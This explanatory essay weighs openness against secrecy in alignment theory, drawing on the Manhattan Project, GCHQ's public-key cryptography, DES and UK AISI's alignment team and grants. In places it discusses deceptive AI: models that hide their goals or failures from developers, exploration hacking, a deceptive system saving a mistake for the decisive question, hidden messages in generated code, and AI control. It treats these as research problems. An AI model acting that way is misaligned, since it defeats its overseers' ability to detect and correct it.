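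Nobody solved the problem. ARC said that several entries contained ideas, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, but most explored approaches it had already considered. It sorted the main ideas into families and published them with counterexamples, so later researchers could avoid repeating them. This is modest support for openness, because a very small team had anticipated most of what nearly 200 proposals contained. The new ideas may still have been worth the money, and the contest probably also introduced ARC to people it might want to hire.

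The problem also gave people in other organisations a shared reference point. In a 2025 discussion of the prover-estimator protocol, Barnes noted that even a better form of debate wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a model may know things it can't justify with an argument a human could follow.

### Reading without replying

A theorist with a clearance could have read every post and paper in both cases and used them in her own work, but she would have needed permission to share anything in return.

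Suppose the theorist had found a stable form of argument that covers many more questions than independent evidence does. Her cleared colleagues could check it, but Barnes couldn't say whether it handled her own original examples. Even if the theorist only asks the Forum for a counterexample to a particular definition of stability, readers may guess what her programme is building. She could disguise the question, but then she might get an answer to a different problem.

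Secrecy also harms outsiders, who might spend a year on a protocol that the secret team has already refuted, or independently rediscover the team's results, as academic cryptographers did with work at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. If outsiders move on to other problems, the secret team will have fewer useful papers to read. How quickly that would happen depends on how many of the field's theorists the programme hires. Hiring two or three would have little effect, but hiring 20 might end much of the public discussion.

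### Too few people checking

The broadest argument against secrecy is *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to hide its progress because they fear competitors, public anger and a shutdown. Only a few dozen people would then work on the system's alignment, and a similarly small group of company leaders and executive-branch officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

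Kokotajlo distinguishes failures that developers can notice and fix from failures that lead the system to keep developers from noticing. Once a system is more capable than its developers and has broad access, a single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic. He therefore thinks the most likely result of a secret project is a misaligned system whose makers believe it is aligned. He compares this with the Manhattan Project physicists' worry that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The physicists could settle the question with calculations, but an AGI project would have to rely more on speculation because its theory is much weaker.

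He used to think that openness would make things worse by encouraging rivals to race, but he now believes they will race about as hard as they can anyway. He accepts that openness would let some dangerous people learn things sooner, but estimates that it would bring "10x-1000x more brainpower" to checking safety arguments, studying the models and doing alignment research. If "a few dozen" means 30 people, that is equivalent to 300 to 30,000 people. He also wants companies to let their employees criticise the safety case publicly without the kind of vetting that pre-publication review involves.

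These multiples are guesses about effort, and they don't measure how many more errors people would find. All the readers who commented on the prover-estimator post missed a mistake that three specialists later caught. But having more readers makes it more likely that the right specialist is among them. A project's leaders can't easily choose that person in advance, because they don't know which mistake they have made. Checking an argument is also easier to divide among people than inventing one, since each critic can work on a different part.

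The danger Kokotajlo describes comes from secrecy, so it applies as much to a company that hides its best model as to a government programme. His argument is more about the safety of particular systems than about theory in general. A classified programme that published its definitions and proofs but kept its models secret would avoid part of the problem, though outsiders couldn't check whether the definitions fitted the models.

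### How much of the discussion is really public?

Much of the discussion in these cases was private, and the public comments came partly from conversations between people who already knew each other. Irving remembers using blackboards at OpenAI, in 2018 or 2019, to sketch his disagreement with Dario Amodei about how good behaviour generalises. In 2025 Barnes supported one of her Forum comments with a document she had written during a discussion with Irving and others, and Irving suggested that she talk through the design of future experiments with a colleague.

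A government could reproduce some of this discussion by giving a dozen theorists security clearances and letting them work together. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, is the usual example of a secret workplace where people argued freely with each other. But Barnes, Irving and Hubinger worked for different employers in 2020 and could still read each other's drafts. Need-to-know rules might prevent that even between two employees of the same classified project.

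Companies already keep a lot from outside theorists. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Resolution, where he now works, may be unable to see many parts of the AI companies' training systems, so it can advise the companies on which methods to try but can't tune those methods for them. A theorist who joins a company instead of a classified programme may therefore still be unable to discuss some of her best evidence. She can probably discuss more of her mathematics. OpenAI, for example, let Barnes and Christiano publish a serious problem with a method that its own staff had invented.

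A team can also criticise itself. Barnes's group found and repaired several flaws before it got stuck, and ARC had already thought of most of the contest entries. Self-criticism failed with the faulty theorem, whose three capable authors missed the error. Three is a small number, though, and a national programme could fund a separate group solely to find mistakes. That group would share the programme's information, but it might also share its assumptions. People who have worked together for years stop noticing assumptions like Irving's unstated one about similar debaters.

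MIRI tried something close to this kind of isolation. In November 2018 it announced that its new research would be "nondisclosed by default", meaning that results would stay internal unless it decided to release them. It worried that some findings might speed up dangerous AI, and it wanted its researchers to think without asking at every step whether an idea was safe to share. Two years later, it said that this research had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. MIRI was judging the research itself, which might have failed in public too. Since MIRI released so little of it, outsiders can't tell whether critics would have spotted the problems sooner.

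### Can AI assistants replace outside critics?

A secret team in 2026 can use AI models to criticise its ideas, which MIRI couldn't do in 2018. Irving says that current models are very good at expanding a theorist's conjectures, proving them or finding counterexamples. Theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check whether a proof is valid, which gives developers a clear signal for training. A classified programme could use such models too, because American companies have offered models on secured government servers since 2024.

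They might well have caught the error in the prover-estimator theorem, where the conclusion didn't follow from the definition. The case doesn't show that they would have, and the academics who found the error may have used AI tools themselves. But this is the sort of outside criticism a secret team could most plausibly replace.

Barnes accepted that the work was technically impressive but objected that it solved a narrower problem than the one people cared about. For now, Irving leaves that judgement and the choice of definitions mainly to people. He says researchers haven't automated the conceptual work of predicting when a safety method will fail as models become more capable, and he considers this a greater danger for alignment than for other AI research. A company usually notices when a mistake has made its model weak, but it might not notice an alignment mistake until too late.

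Models are also poor at sustained argument. According to Irving, they lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial back-and-forth, whereas people can debate for hours and make dozens of points. An assistant can therefore give a theorist a good first objection, but may be much less use once she has replied to it. She can check any counterexample it gives her. But if it reports finding none, and she is working on systems that pretend to share their makers' goals, she has to consider whether it is one of those systems.

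Conceptual work may come to depend less on open discussion during the life of a government programme. Irving expects models to improve quickly at tasks that depend on judgement, and doubts that their judgement will lag years behind their mathematical ability. If he is right, a secret team could lose less by being cut off from human critics in 2028 than it would today, because models could provide some of the criticism, but the team would have to decide how far to trust it.

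## What did secrecy do to theorists in earlier secret programmes?

Earlier secret programmes produced excellent theory when they had enough good critics inside. The physicists at Los Alamos could argue with each other because they had pressed the army to relax its rules within the laboratory. Three mathematicians at GCHQ invented public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic, but their work was secret, so the public got it only when academics invented it again years later.

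### Need-to-know and the atomic bomb

In 1942, physicists at eight American universities and institutes were doing much of the physics behind the atomic bomb, and the physicist John Manley spent that summer travelling between them to pass on results. The project already had a need-to-know rule, which forced old friends such as Edward Teller and Leo Szilard, a physicist in Chicago, to withhold information from each other. Late that year, Szilard complained that the rule "poisons the discussion" even of subjects that nobody had restricted (quoted in Thorpe and Shapin, 2000, *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*).

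General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". He also thought it made his people "stick to their knitting" and reminded them that the project existed to make a product, not to satisfy their curiosity. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* likewise says he wanted scientists to avoid research with no direct use for the bomb. An official who thinks this way might keep need-to-know rules even for harmless information. That could hinder conceptual work, where a theorist often doesn't know which question is useful until she has tried several.

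Isidor Rabi, who worked mainly on radar, ran into another problem. The US Navy asked him to develop a device but didn't think he needed to know how the navy would use it. He told the officers to bring in people who understood radar, aircraft and tactics so that they could all discuss what the navy needed. A theorist who doesn't know the purpose of her work can easily solve the wrong problem. Barnes made roughly this objection to the prover-estimator protocol.

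Secrecy and military control also affected who was willing to work at Los Alamos. Groves wanted the senior scientists there to become army officers, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, his choice for scientific director, agreed. Rabi and another physicist, Robert Bacher, threatened to stay away. They expected military rank to stop people from criticising their superiors, and Rabi later said that "none of us would come". Oppenheimer warned that many others would back out too. Groves gave way, and the University of California managed the laboratory. When Bacher accepted his post, he attached a resignation that would take effect on the day the army took over, but the army never took over.

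Even so, Edward Condon, a theoretical physicist and the associate director of Los Alamos, resigned in April 1943, within weeks of the scientists' arrival. One reason he gave was the obsession with security and compartmentalisation. The physicists had unusual bargaining power because Groves couldn't build the bomb without them. Leading alignment theorists might have some of the same power over a government already committed to a programme, but a junior recruit would have very little.

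### What the physicists could discuss inside the fence

The solution at Los Alamos was to treat the whole laboratory as one compartment. The scientists could get information from the project's other sites when they needed it, but could send nothing out without Groves's approval. In May 1943, the theorist Hans Bethe proposed a regular colloquium where staff would hear about each other's work. The laboratory's governing board agreed but wanted the meetings "carefully supervised".

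Oppenheimer used the first colloquium to review the entire programme, which disturbed Groves. They compromised by admitting only people who had a scientific degree and whose colleagues had vouched for them, which excluded most of the technicians. Speakers could mention work at other sites, such as the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, only if it was relevant to Los Alamos. Teller objected that this test was vague and defeated the purpose of a meeting meant to encourage new ideas. He had a point, since nobody can tell which facts will matter to an idea before someone has it.

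Several physicists believed this openness improved their work. Victor Weisskopf wrote that Oppenheimer knew "each one must know the whole thing if he was to be creative". Rudolf Peierls remembered a "completely free exchange of information between its scientific members". AI Frontiers, however, says people at Los Alamos could talk about their work only with their closest colleagues. That may have been true for the technicians, but it doesn't match what the physicists remembered.

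The colloquium may have helped the physics less than these memories suggest. David Hawkins, a philosopher who worked at Los Alamos, thought it mattered more for the sense of common effort than for the information it provided, and Groves agreed. Weisskopf said a smaller committee gave people the feeling of knowing what was really going on, and that this feeling was important even if it was an illusion. Most of this testimony also comes from people who had enjoyed themselves. Rabi later reminded Weisskopf that not everyone had shared their "mood of exaltation" and that tension on the site had been extreme.

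### Why the inside could replace the outside

Los Alamos could do without outside readers partly because so many of the physicists who could have filled that role already worked there. Bethe, Teller, Weisskopf, Peierls and Enrico Fermi were all on site, and Rabi came as a consultant. A physicist who doubted a calculation could often ask one of the best people in the world to check it in person. Oppenheimer had first guessed that about six scientists might be enough, but by May 1945 the laboratory employed just over 2,200 people, about half of them soldiers with technical training.

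Today's vetting rules would make such a concentration harder. Peierls was a British citizen, and Fermi did secret work on the bomb for about two years before he became an American citizen in July 1944. The present citizenship rule would have kept both from a full clearance.

Openness inside the laboratory also did serious harm. Klaus Fuchs, a theorist in the British group, was passing information about the bomb to the Soviet Union, and he had much more to pass on because he could talk freely with his colleagues. So Groves's worry was justified. In alignment research, a similar leak would matter mainly if it involved dual-use results.

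The physicists could also learn from experiments that a design was wrong, a check that alignment theorists mostly lack. Los Alamos originally planned to set off a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of the metal into another, as in a gun. In 1944, measurements of how many neutrons the plutonium gave off showed that this would be too slow. The laboratory switched to implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Implosion had been a marginal effort until then, but by July 1945 the two main divisions working on it had almost 35 percent of the staff. That month the physicists successfully tested the bomb in the desert.

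Researchers found the flaw in the gun design by measurement, without needing an outside reader to point it out. An alignment theorist has no comparable way to measure whether a system is only pretending to share its makers' goals.

The bomb's success is also a poor measure of how well theory does under secrecy. Goldberg (1995) stresses in *Groves and the Scientists* that the scientists' contribution was crucial but only one of many the project needed, and Groves understood this. The factories that made the uranium and plutonium, for instance, were huge projects in themselves.

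The arrangement lasted only a little over two years before the war ended, and most of the scientists accepted it as a way to beat Nazi Germany to the bomb. In 1945 Oppenheimer gave lukewarm support to a bill that would have put atomic research under tight government control. Time magazine reported that he thought some secrecy necessary but told Congress that total control shouldn't be the "pattern for the future". Theorists in a standing alignment programme would have to accept such conditions for much longer, and probably without a war.

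### A secret invention in cryptography

GCHQ's mathematicians are a closer comparison to conceptual alignment researchers, because they needed little equipment and worked mainly with definitions and proofs. They were trying to find a way to send secret messages without first sharing a secret key.

Public-key cryptography lets people send secret messages without first having to deliver a shared secret key safely, as traditional encryption requires. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, compares it to a post office that hands out copies of Bob's padlock. Anyone can lock a message in a box with the padlock, but only Bob can open it, using a key that he keeps. The mathematical version of the padlock is a calculation that anyone can do but only Bob can reverse.

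James Ellis, who worked in the part of GCHQ that protected British communications, began thinking about how to deliver keys in the 1960s, when this had become difficult for the armed forces. Like everyone else, he assumed that the sender and recipient needed to share a secret. Ellis writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that an old Bell Telephone report changed his mind. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the recipient could subtract it because he knew what he had added.

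The scheme was impractical, but it showed Ellis that secure communication was possible if the recipient took part in the encryption. One night in bed he asked himself whether this could work for ordinary written messages, and he found a proof within minutes. It used three enormous look-up tables, which an enemy could also have:

1. The recipient chooses a secret number, looks it up in the first table and openly sends the result to the sender.
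2. The sender uses that result and his message to find an entry in the second table, and sends it back.
3. The recipient uses this entry and his secret number to find the original message in the third table.

If the tables are large and random enough, nobody can recover the message without the secret number. The tables would normally be far too large to build, so Ellis had shown only that such a system could exist. He circulated the proof inside the agency in January 1970.

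Ellis said he was weak at number theory, and he left the practical methods to others. According to Singh, nobody at GCHQ could supply the mathematics until two Cambridge graduates, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, did so more than three years later.

Cocks's method, from November 1973, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but finding them from their product is very hard. In a toy version, Bob picks the primes 5 and 7 and announces their product, 35. To send him the message 2, Alice raises 2 to the power 35, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 18. Because Bob knows the two primes, he can work out which powers will undo this. 18 to the power 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 18 to the power 3 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The only number below 35 that fits both is 2, Alice's message. With primes hundreds of digits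 long, an eavesdropper who sees only the product can't feasibly find the primes.

*Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) suggested another way to carry out Ellis's idea. It works like sending a box with two padlocks. Alice locks the box and sends it to Bob, who adds his own padlock and returns it. She removes hers and sends the box back, and he removes his. Williamson later found a simpler method that lets two people agree on a secret number in public. For example, everyone knows the numbers 3 and 17, while Alice secretly picks 3 and Bob secretly picks 5. Each raises the public 3 to their secret power, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, so Alice sends 10 and Bob sends 5. Alice then raises Bob's 5 to the power 3, and Bob raises Alice's 10 to the power 5. When they divide by 17, both get a remainder of 6, which they can use as a key. Real systems use much larger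 numbers.

### The same ideas in public

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in California, proposed public-key cryptography in 1976 without knowing about any of this. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the method based on primes the next year, and it is called RSA after their initials.

| Idea | Inside GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
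| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 |
| Method based on multiplying primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, written up in August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |
| Method based on the "knapsack" problem | Not anticipated | Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 |

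GCHQ was more than six years ahead with the general idea and more than three with the method based on primes. But it took almost four years to get from the idea to the method, whereas the public researchers took less than one. One likely reason is that Diffie and Hellman's paper could reach any interested mathematician, including three at another university, while Ellis could consult only his colleagues. This is a single comparison, though, and luck could explain much of the difference.

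The secret mathematicians were also less sure that their methods were secure. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) admitted that he had come to "doubt the whole theory" because he had no proof that an enemy couldn't break his method. He conceded that this might be no more serious than the lack of such a proof for ordinary encryption, but his doubts were one reason he took so long to write the paper. Academic cryptographers later gained confidence in RSA by publishing it and inviting hundreds of strangers to attack it, but Williamson couldn't do this with a secret method.

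The idea made little visible progress inside the agency for reasons besides secrecy. Robert Hannigan, then GCHQ's director, said in a 2016 speech, *Front doors and strong locks*, that the high cost of computer processing had made early development difficult. He also credited academics and the young internet industry with making strong encryption cheap and widely available, and admitted that GCHQ had been "not instinctively keen to share with academia". Even if Cocks had published in 1973, people might not have used his method much until computers became cheaper and the internet created a need for it. How much GCHQ itself used the method is unclear, because Ellis deliberately left specific applications out of his history.

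Public researchers contributed new ideas as well as publicity. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits Diffie and Hellman with introducing both digital signatures and public-key cryptography. To sign a message, the owner of a private key reverses the usual order and applies her key first. Anyone with the public key can then check that the message came from her. Without something like this, an impostor can hand out his own public key and claim it is Bob's. In late 1977, people at GCHQ worried that this might make public-key cryptography unusable, and Ellis doesn't claim that they invented signatures.

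RSA was also more flexible than Cocks's version, which is a special case of it. RSA's users could encrypt with a small power, which made the calculation much faster. Researchers in the open field also made mistakes. Ellis pointed out that nobody in his closed community had anticipated the knapsack schemes, but that those schemes had weak security.

The American government first responded to the academic work by trying to make it secret. According to Diffie and Landau (2002), it sought the same "born classified" control over cryptography that the Energy Department claimed over atomic energy. It didn't get that power, and university cryptographers kept publishing.

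### What happened to the inventors

Ellis, Cocks and Williamson got no public credit for more than twenty years. Schneier (1998) reports in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ began releasing their papers in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died. By then, the methods were named after other people. Diffie accepted the claim that GCHQ had invented them in parallel, according to *Going to war over prime numbers* in Times Higher Education.

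Even inside the agency, colleagues credited Ellis with Williamson's method of agreeing on a key, because Ellis had described it so often. He corrected them in the history he wrote. In a field that publishes, a dated paper normally settles who did what.

Cocks stayed at GCHQ and later became its chief mathematician, so the lack of recognition didn't drive him away. Hannigan said the agency had published several of Cocks's later results promptly. Cocks had also joined as a young graduate with no public reputation to give up. A leading alignment theorist who already has one, and who gets her best criticism from people who know her work, might find the same terms much less attractive.

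### When the secret side stayed ahead

In another area of cryptography, a secret team kept its lead for well over a decade. In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). About ten IBM developers worked on it, with several consultants and technical advice from the NSA. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that nobody outside the NSA had the expertise to analyse the cipher when IBM submitted it.

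The IBM team knew a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a way he has chosen. DES combines both messages with the same secret key, which cancels out when he compares the results, so he can follow the difference through the cipher.

DES sends small groups of digits through tables called S-boxes. For any given difference between two inputs, there are 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences, so a perfectly even table would produce each output difference for two pairs. In one DES table, one input difference produces the same output difference for eight pairs, and half of the 16 output differences never occur. An attacker who encrypts enough pairs of messages can use such patterns to work out the key.

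Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed how he and his IBM colleagues had protected the cipher. They allowed no output difference to occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, and they arranged the tables so that an attacker would have to get past many of them. Because of these measures, the attacker would need the target machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of his choice, which is infeasible.

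The team knew about the attack by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, it kept the technique secret because it worked against many ciphers, and publishing it would have reduced the United States' advantage over other countries. Outside researchers published parts of the idea in 1988 and the full method in 1990. In the early years there were too few of them to have much chance of catching up. A small closed team can evidently stay ahead for a long time when few outsiders are working on the same problem.

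IBM published the DES cipher but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected that it contained a hidden weakness. They had some reason to, because the NSA had shortened the key by more than half, which made it easier to guess. Outsiders couldn't tell which of the unexplained choices made the cipher stronger and which made it weaker. Companies would be in the same position if a secret alignment team gave them a training method and asked them to trust it.

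Other designers also kept building ciphers without protection against the attack. One such cipher was FEAL, from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Researchers broke versions of it with the new methods between 1988 and 1990. An agency that reads foreign messages may want foreign ciphers to be weak. But a government that discovered a flaw in a popular alignment method would have much less reason to want other countries' developers to keep using it, since a powerful misaligned system could harm everyone. So the usual argument for keeping a codebreaking discovery secret doesn't apply well to the discovery that a safety method fails.

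### How intelligence agencies keep mathematicians

People often call the NSA the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, though it doesn't publish how many it employs. It has clearly recruited able people despite secrecy, polygraphs and limits on publication, although some mathematicians refuse to do intelligence work for moral reasons.

The agency recruits many theorists before they have built a public career. A summer programme gives selected undergraduates security clearances and lets them work on the agency's real problems. The agency has also funded unclassified research at universities and brought in professors on sabbatical, which lets academics take part without leaving their field for good.

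Staff in secret programmes can still give internal talks, write internal papers and earn a reputation among colleagues who understand their work. Ellis explained that cryptographers work in "closed communities" large enough to maintain the quality of their work while keeping it from outsiders. Staff also see problems that no university can offer.

A government would find it harder to do this with alignment theory. An intelligence agency can hire a graduate who has learned number theory at any good university and teach her the secret part, but alignment has no such standard training. At GCHQ, Cocks and Williamson could make progress as newcomers because Ellis had already reduced the problem to a precise mathematical question. Alignment theorists spend much of their time looking for a question that clear.

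But secrecy does not always prevent conceptual breakthroughs, since Ellis found his question alone inside a secret agency. He needed one unusual idea from an old report and a problem that his employer understood very well. For the next three years, he lacked someone who could take the idea further.

### How similar is alignment?

Alignment theory now has a small but active public field, so it resembles cryptography in 1977 more than in 1970, when GCHQ lost little by ignoring academics, who had hardly begun to work on the subject. A secret alignment team would first have to choose whether to join the existing public discussion or compete with it.

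A government programme could try to recruit most of the theorists, as Los Alamos did with physicists. There are few enough that they would fit into one building, perhaps a few dozen. But they work for rival companies, nonprofits and universities in several countries, and they have other options. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a startup if the government told them to move to rural North Dakota.

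Experiments could also replace some outside criticism. The team could train a model to hide a particular goal and see whether a theorist's test for deception exposed it. If the test failed, she would find out without asking anyone on the Forum. If it worked, she still wouldn't know whether it would catch a model that had learned to deceive without anyone intending it. Williamson had a similar problem, but GCHQ at least had some of the world's best codebreakers to attack his method. Nobody yet has comparable experience of catching AI systems that hide their goals.

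How much the team would lose by keeping its results secret also depends on who builds the most advanced AI. The atomic bomb had to work only for the government that made it, whereas public-key cryptography became valuable because strangers around the world used the same methods. If a national project built the only highly capable system, its theorists might need to convince only the project's own engineers. If private companies build such systems, as they do now, a secret alignment method will protect nobody until the government shares it with them, and they will want to know why it works.

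## What happened when the British government hired alignment theorists?

UK AISI hired Geoffrey Irving, one of the best-known alignment theorists, built a team around him and let the team argue in public. Two years later, he and several colleagues left to start a nonprofit. Neither his own account nor the nonprofit's founding post cites secrecy, vetting or pay as a reason.

### How the team began

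Irving accepted a job at AISI in December 2023 and moved there from Google DeepMind in April 2024. He didn't go there to do theory. In *Why I joined AISI* (October 2024), he wrote that safety was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to understand the risks and help developers coordinate. He also thought that technical work close to policy was even shorter of people, especially senior people, than other safety work. All but one of the many people he asked for advice thought AISI was the better choice.

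The move was also a personal relief for Irving. Safety research at a company can speed up AI development as well as make it safer. He believed the benefits often outweighed the harm, but he was uncomfortable with the trade-off.

Most of AISI's technical work then was testing models. While deciding whether to join, Irving asked what he would do if other people were already handling the testing. Someone asked what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He soon spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

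Irving had expected to give up most of his technical safety research, because AI companies had better access to the newest models. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he called this "a bad take". He had come to think that the companies' safety teams used a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent researchers could try others.

By mid-2025 UK AISI had an alignment team headed by Benjamin Hilton, who knew the civil service from working at the Treasury and the Cabinet Office and had also worked at 80,000 Hours. Irving, who had come from the AI companies, led the research. AISI advertised for a research manager to look after its complexity theorists, game theorists and other specialists.

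### Who could join

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has light entry rules for a body that works closely with the security services. According to its August 2026 notice, recruits need a criminal record check and the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, the lowest British level of vetting. AISI strongly prefers people eligible for the Counter-Terrorist Check, and it says in the advertisement if a job requires more. The notice was for a different area of research, so the rules for a theory post may have differed slightly.

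People of any nationality can apply to UK AISI, though it says only that it "may be able to" offer a job to those who don't meet the civil service's usual nationality rules. Its careers page gives two years of recent residence in Britain as the usual minimum for the Counter-Terrorist Check and the Security Check. Departments normally require three years for the first and five for the second. An American who had just finished a doctorate in London could probably qualify for both. Someone who had just arrived in the country would not meet that minimum, but AISI could still consider her.

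Recruits can publish and work with outsiders, and AISI helps pay for conferences and external collaborations. It also offers them access to several companies' models before release.

### Turning a safety argument into separate problems

UK AISI's alignment team posted its research agenda on the Alignment Forum on 7 May 2025, the day after AISI published its general research agenda. The team planned to start by sketching the safety case that a developer would one day have to make for a particular alignment method. Where the sketch needed a proof or an experiment that didn't exist, the team would try to state the gap as a precise problem in an established field. It would then look for specialists in that field who had never worked on alignment and fund them to solve the problem.

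The team began with debate, the method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. A developer who had trained a system this way would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers if the system plays well enough.
3. The system will behave in a similar way after release.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

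The team's main attempt to support the second claim was the prover-estimator protocol. The first claim fails if a model deliberately avoids trying the behaviour its trainers want to reinforce, which researchers call exploration hacking. The team hoped learning theory, the mathematics of how systems learn from data, could help rule this out.

The fourth claim is hard to defend, although it sounds modest. The team wanted "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a system will meet a given standard if its developers use enough good data, training time and computing power. A system that met the standard could still make occasional mistakes, such as one wrong answer in 10,000. A random mistake would probably do little harm, but a deceptive system could save its mistake for the question that matters most.

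The team focused on honesty first because a deceptive system could hide the information its developers most needed. Researchers could also use an honest system to help with the rest of alignment without worrying that it would sabotage their work. But debate rewards correct answers, and an honest system can still be wrong, so the team still faced the basic conceptual problem of defining honesty mathematically, among other open problems.

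Several of the team's other outputs described problems. One concerned human debate judges who are reliably wrong about certain topics. The team proposed assuming that judges answer a small, unknown share of possible questions wrongly, say 1 percent. Theorists would then look for a form of debate that detects whether changing those answers could reverse the result, and reports uncertainty if it could. Nobody would have to know in advance which questions the judges get wrong.

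Another problem, "unexploitable search", arises because most requests have many acceptable answers. A model asked for code could choose a version that works but is easy to break into later, or one that contains a hidden message. The team wanted an algorithm that would randomize the choice in a way the model couldn't exploit.

A third problem was to find the situations in which a model would behave badly. The team treated this as a separate task, which gave people who study the inside of models a narrower goal than explaining an entire network. It also let theorists working on debate assume that someone else would solve this problem.

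According to the agenda, there were enough well-defined problems for ten times as many theorists as the field then had, and people could work on most of them independently. If so, dividing conceptual work is less of a problem than the field's critics think. However, the estimate came from a team that was looking for applicants, and it covers only problems that are already defined. A few people first had to decide that debate was a good method and that these four claims were the right ones.

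### How outsiders answered

The first published comment on the agenda came from a reader who didn't expect debate to work but was glad that the team had found smaller problems that would be useful for other methods too. The reader argued that some concepts are too broad to define first and apply later. "Systematic human error" might be one, because in a detailed enough model of a person, every error is systematic. Researchers might have to let an AI system learn such concepts gradually and study how to make that safe.

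The team agreed that its results should be useful beyond debate. It explained the idea about a small share of wrong answers and promised a separate post on it within about a week. It also said that writing the agenda had made exploration hacking seem like a larger part of the problem, which the team found encouraging because exploration hacking might be solvable. Another reader suggested their own technique for making models more honest.

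The team even disclosed a weakness in an unpublished proof. The proof, for the prover-estimator protocol, required one debater to estimate probabilities accurately, and the team asked in its agenda whether anyone could relax that requirement. AISI's managers had presumably approved this kind of exchange.

The Forum was less useful for other posts. In August 2025 the team published lists of research problems in fields such as probability and learning theory. Three that Hilton posted on LessWrong got no comments, unlike the June post about the prover-estimator protocol. Many of the specialists the team wanted to reach had never worked on alignment, so they probably didn't read either site. The team reached them by offering grants.

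### The Alignment Project

AISI launched its grant fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with more than £15 million. It grouped its research questions by academic discipline so that a mathematician or psychologist could go straight to the part they understood. The questions covered both alignment and AI control, which means preventing an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to.

That was a large sum for the field at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

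ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* reports that universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply, subject to due diligence. Most grants would be between £50,000 and £1 million. A theorist could therefore work on the government's problems without moving to Britain or becoming a civil servant.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (February 2026) says it shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 applications. The fund had grown to £27 million by then, which would average about £450,000 per project if all of it went to those 60.

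The winners included well-known researchers from outside alignment. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT proposed to study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Developers have much more control over a system's memory than an employer has over a person's, so one of their questions was what developers could gain by making a system forget things. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford proposed a training method with more predictable results. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, got money for a system in which one part suggests hypotheses and another checks them.

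Government staff worked closely with applicants. UK AISI gave each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor", who spent four weeks helping to improve the proposal. Grant-holders could also discuss ideas with a member of AISI's alignment team throughout their projects. A classified programme could fund outsiders too, but its staff would have to be careful about what they revealed in such conversations.

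Some of the terms suited universities better than individuals. AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, after the researchers had reported on agreed milestones, so someone without savings or an employer might struggle to start. Milestones are also easier to set for an experiment than for a search for the right definition, which can produce no results for a year.

The British government provided only part of the fund's money. UK AISI's list of backers also includes Canadian and Australian government bodies, charities, and the companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The fund therefore depended partly on companies that build or sell the systems its researchers were trying to make safe.

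AISI did not explain in its August 2026 notice why the promised second round was unlikely to happen that year. By then, several members of the team that ran the first round had left.

### Who left, and what they said

In June 2026, researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, an alignment nonprofit, announced an organisation called Sequent. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) described its plans as "a portfolio of under-resourced research bets". Two weeks after the launch, the founders renamed it Resolution because, as Irving explained on the Forum, a friend of his already had a start-up called Sequent.

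Resolution's founding post names three people from AISI: Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. More members of the alignment team were joining them. The founders from Timaeus included Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who had given up a tenured job to work on alignment.

Irving says he left for family reasons. He told 80,000 Hours that it was better for his partner to be back in the United States, and that he could do his work only in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. UK AISI announced a San Francisco office in May 2024, but its August 2026 notice lists only British locations. A researcher who has to move abroad may therefore have to leave a national institute even if she likes everything else about it.

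In *Reflections on AISI*, he called the job he was leaving his favourite so far, invited experienced researchers to replace him and said he would stay on as an adviser. He also said that government friction at AISI had in many ways decreased, because managers who used their freedom to get results tended to be given more of it.

He gave a slightly more mixed account of the bureaucracy in the interview. He said AISI was a little less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined. It became somewhat more bureaucratic as it grew, but staff kept simplifying its procedures and he thought it had ended up in a good place.

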